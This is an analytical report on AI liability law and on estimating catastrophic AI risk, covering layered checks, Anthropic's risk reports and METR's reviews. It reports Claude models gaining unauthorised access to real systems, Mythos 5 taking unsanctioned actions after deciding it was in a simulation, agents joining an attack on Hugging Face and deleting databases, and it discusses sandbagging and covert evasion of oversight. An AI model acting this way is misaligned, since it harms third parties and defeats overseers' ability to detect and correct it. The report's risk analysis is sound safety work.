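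Bans on a supplier have gaps too. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Lin later struck down the designation, but under it the Pentagon could have removed every copy of the model and still run code that Claude wrote.

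### Who answers in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role, which can change. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give integrators technical documentation. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone can repay a loan, the provider must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents to the provider. Through these reports, providers would learn about some effects they otherwise wouldn't see.

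Article 25 covers companies that change a product. If the lender began using its letter-writing product to decide who gets a loan, it would take on a provider's duties because that use is high-risk. The original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have governed Claude's use in Maven even if Maven had been European.

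The AI Act mostly sets duties in advance, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation afterwards. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, and a manufacturer is also liable for defects that its later updates introduce. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers should help people who don't know which part of a system failed.

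The directive protects individuals, not companies. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, except data used for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database. A business in that position depends on its contracts, which the supplier often writes.

Deployers have had little success in blaming the software itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay. The conversation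 took place in November 2022, so the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

California has put a similar rule into statute. Since January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that their part caused the harm, or argue that someone else shares the fault. If a Californian borrower loses money because of a wrong letter, the lender might therefore blame the product, the integrator might blame the model, and the provider might say it never saw the letter.

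## Which routes could lead to catastrophe, and how the risk is estimated

If a borrower loses money because of a wrong letter, a court can order the lender to repay it. After a catastrophe, the people owed compensation may be dead and no company could afford to pay it, so preventing one requires estimating the risk in advance. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". None of the incidents described so far was anywhere near that severe.

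### Counting what gets past the checks

The expected number of harmful effects on a route is the number of outputs, times the share that would do harm if nothing stopped them, times the chance of passing each check in turn. For each check, the relevant chance is the one for outputs that earlier checks have already let through. With two checks:

expected harmful effects = *N* × *h* × *m*₁ × *m*₂

Here *N* is the number of outputs and *h* is the share of them that is harmful. The first check misses a share *m*₁ of the harmful outputs, and the second check misses a share *m*₂ of what the first one missed.

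Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models produce a million outputs a year and one in a thousand would do harm. Two reviewers read every output, and each would miss 10% of the 1,000 harmful ones working alone. The first reviewer misses 100. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 10 harmful outputs get through. If both reviewers miss exactly the same outputs, all 100 get through.

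Two checks rarely miss harmful outputs independently. Two reviewers may have the same training or rely on the same summary, and the second may read less carefully because the first has approved. Similarly, an agent that writes the tests for its own code may repeat its mistakes in the tests. Estimating how often both checks fail therefore requires running them on the same harmful outputs and counting how many both miss, not just measuring how often each fails alone.

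The overlap also affects which check to add. In the invented example, a second reviewer who misses half of what the first missed would let through 50 harmful outputs. A cruder check that misses 30% of harmful outputs, but for unrelated reasons, would let through only 30. Limits on permissions can be this kind of check, because they don't depend on anyone reading carefully.

The harmful share is also hard to estimate because it depends on what a model is doing. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according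 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Neither figure would help an ordinary office, such as an accounts department, much in estimating its own risk. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to reach anyone. The institute's testers, by contrast, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, turned off its cybersecurity safeguards and set it a hacking challenge.

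The formula also counts a lost file and a ruined city as one effect each, so an estimate for catastrophes needs a separate, far smaller harmful share. Experience can't measure such a small share well. If a million independent actions pass without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. At that upper limit, a billion actions would cause about 3,000 disasters. One model's actions aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

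### Harm that continues until someone stops it

When a failure keeps doing damage until someone stops it, the total harm is roughly the rate of damage times how long it runs. For example, a faulty billing agent that overcharges 200 customers an hour (another invented figure) would affect 100 people if a clerk stopped it after half an hour, but 12,000 if it ran for a 60-hour weekend.

A model's intrusion can go unnoticed for months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company for missing one of its models' intrusions for about three months. The office pointed out that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's first search also missed an intrusion from January 2026, which the company found in August. The models had presumably stopped work long before then, so these delays don't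 measure how long the damage lasted. But if a model had left a harmful program running, the program could have operated for months.

Stopping a fault early matters even more if the damage spreads. If a fault harms one machine a day, stopping it after five days instead of ten halves the number of machines harmed. If the number of newly harmed machines doubles each day, starting from one, the total is 31 after five days and 1,023 after ten.

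### Four patterns

A single irreversible act, such as the PocketOS deletion, can be over before anyone could respond, so only earlier checks can prevent the harm. Such an act would be catastrophic if it destroyed something that millions of people depend on and nobody could restore, such as a country's payment records and all their backups, or if it released something that nobody could recall, such as a pathogen. No observed act comes close to either. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that figure is little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe because minor acts, such as sending an embarrassing email, are irreversible too.

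Small errors can also accumulate, perhaps for years, because none is bad enough to raise an alarm. They usually do limited harm, since some cancel out and people fix others. They could become catastrophic if they all pushed in the same direction and weakened something people rely on to detect danger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) lists one such possibility, called diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many safety research tasks. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that a later, more powerful model was safe. The nearest observed examples are unpatched software flaws and thinner code review, and both fall far short of catastrophe. But a lack of evidence is less reassuring for this pattern than for a sudden disaster, because each error can look like ordinary mediocre work.

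When many users depend on one model, the average number of failures can be a poor measure of the danger. If 1,000 hospitals each have a record system with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one system fails per day. When the failures are independent, ten or more systems would fail together on only about one day in ten million, and patients could usually go to a hospital nearby. If all the systems instead depend on one model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. Such a shared failure could be catastrophic if it lasted, affected power or water as well, and left staff with no manual way to work.

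The closest example of a simultaneous failure is probably the sudden loss of Claude across US federal agencies, which was disruptive but didn't stop the government from working. Many agents can also cause harm by acting together. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation by Redwood Research and METR summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). During the incident, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack had only one target, but it shows that large numbers of agents can already contribute to the same harmful effect.

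Finally, a model could influence a single major decision, such as whether to go to war. The decision may depend on just one output, so a low average error rate provides little reassurance. Ministers, advisers and officers all have to agree, but if they all rely on the same analysis, they may all miss the same mistake. Anthropic's February report includes "decision sabotage within major governments" among the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

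No public evidence shows that a language model has changed the outcome of a decision of that kind. The nearest case is probably the Pentagon's use of Claude to sort intelligence, though Claude's influence on commanders is unknown. Only in this pattern, of the four, could an unintentional error in a single piece of text be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is also the hardest pattern for outsiders to investigate.

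### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic has published the most detailed estimates covered here. They focus on models that powerful organisations, such as AI companies and governments, use heavily, for example to write a large amount of critical code. In this threat model, the AI interferes with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, perhaps without anyone noticing at the time. Anthropic prioritises cases in which the chance of a global catastrophe would rise by at least half, for example from a hypothetical 2% to 3%.

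Anthropic considers such harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing their output. In February it called the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood would then also depend on how inclined the models were to cause harm and how closely people watched them.

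For its April update, Anthropic separately assessed the risk that a model would attempt a harmful action and the risk that the attempt would succeed. The method is the same multiplication as before, except that a single term covers all the checks.

Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen. Anthropic (2025) described the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and in April 2026 it described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic publishes these ratings without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

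The ratings also don't always cover the same harms. In February, Anthropic counted honest mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April update left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, although honest mistakes contributed to several of the deletions described earlier.

Some incidents are hard to categorise. By Anthropic's account, quoted in Casar's letter, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a criticism that Anthropic told Congress such incidents came from a misconfiguration and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, and that the company then walked the statement back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration explains the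 model's access to the internet, but not why it went ahead after recognising the danger.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The most important is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around human oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic hasn't seen signs of severe, widespread misalignment, and if models can't hide it, the lack of signs is good evidence that it isn't there. But several parts of the argument depend on this claim. If it were false, tests before release and experience afterwards could both look reassuring because models were hiding their misalignment.

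### What METR concluded

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

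METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

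A risk that is low because models aren't capable enough may not stay low for long. To see why, suppose a harmful plan needs a certain number of steps, every step has to work, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The table gives the chance that the whole plan works:

| Chance of success at each step | Plan with 5 steps | Plan with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
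| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

A 50-step plan almost always fails if each step is 90% reliable, but usually works if each step is 99% reliable. This calculation is simplified, since a model can sometimes retry a failed step, and a defender who notices one step can sometimes stop the whole plan. But it shows how modest improvements at each step could take a long plan from nearly impossible to likely within a few generations of models.

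METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR studied the pace of improvement and the risks of automated research, which could speed up AI development and upset the balance of power within and between countries. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI is speeding up AI research, an assurance based on the limits of today's models will become outdated sooner.

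Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is too immature for outsiders to verify companies' claims in the usual way. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. She wants the evidence made public so that people can develop standards instead of relying on private judgement. On that view, METR's agreement with Anthropic is a second informed opinion, and both may be making some of the same mistakes.

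### Biological thresholds

Making a biological weapon would take many steps, any of which could fail or attract attention. But biological weapons combine two of the problems above, because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release and the number of infections can keep growing.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns whether a model could help individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain existing types of weapon. The higher one concerns whether a model could help groups with moderate resources, possibly including experts, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from existing types of weapon as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It changed its definition of the higher threshold in August.

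Models that reach the lower threshold get stronger protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached this threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

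The trial in which mid-2025 models didn't measurably help novices finish a core set of laboratory tasks is evidence about the lower threshold. It is much weaker evidence about the higher one, because a team with experts already has skills that the novices lacked. Amodei has written that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strong because the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people, and that it has detected and blocked what may have been attempts to use the models for biological weapons. Each blocked attempt shows that a check worked in that case, but the total doesn't reveal how many other attempts got through.

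A check can also be missing without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so most of the chats were probably harmless. But any dangerous request among them went unfiltered, regardless of how well the filters had performed in earlier tests. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its February rating upwards, though not above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A risk estimate therefore has to include the chance that a check isn't running, which may be the larger part of the risk if the filter works well when it's on.

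### Will ordinary friction hold?

The case for optimism is that a harmful output usually has to get past many obstacles before it does damage. Banks limit transfers, courts reverse unlawful decisions, and laboratory work goes wrong. Lemkin, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club all got their data back. Many of these obstacles are unrelated, so they should fail together less often than two tired reviewers would. To cause a catastrophe, a model or a person using one would have to get past a long series of them, which still seems very unlikely for most harms.

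The opposing view is that people are removing these obstacles because they also slow useful work. Coding agents increasingly run without asking for approval, and people write fewer review comments per line of code. Anthropic reported in April that it used Mythos Preview widely, both with and without frequent human involvement, and that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the August report's topics. Critics also cite a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which Amodei considers ordinary business.

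Friction also protects people from human attackers, and that protection is weakening. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described attackers who use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A criminal who once had time to attack ten companies may now have time to attack a hundred. If each company's defences are as good as before, the expected number of successful attacks rises tenfold.

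In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, its automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, so replacing people with the program should greatly reduce small, ordinary accidents. But the testers' mistakes were at least partly independent of one another, whereas every copy of the program is likely to miss the same command. The replacement could therefore make it easier for one rare mistake to happen at once everywhere the program is used.

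The optimistic case is strongest for harms like a deleted database, where someone notices quickly and a copy exists. It is much weaker for the release of a pathogen or a decision to start a war, which later obstacles can't undo. Companies also have some incentive to remove the obstacles that come before the act, because an approval step slows their work every day, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.
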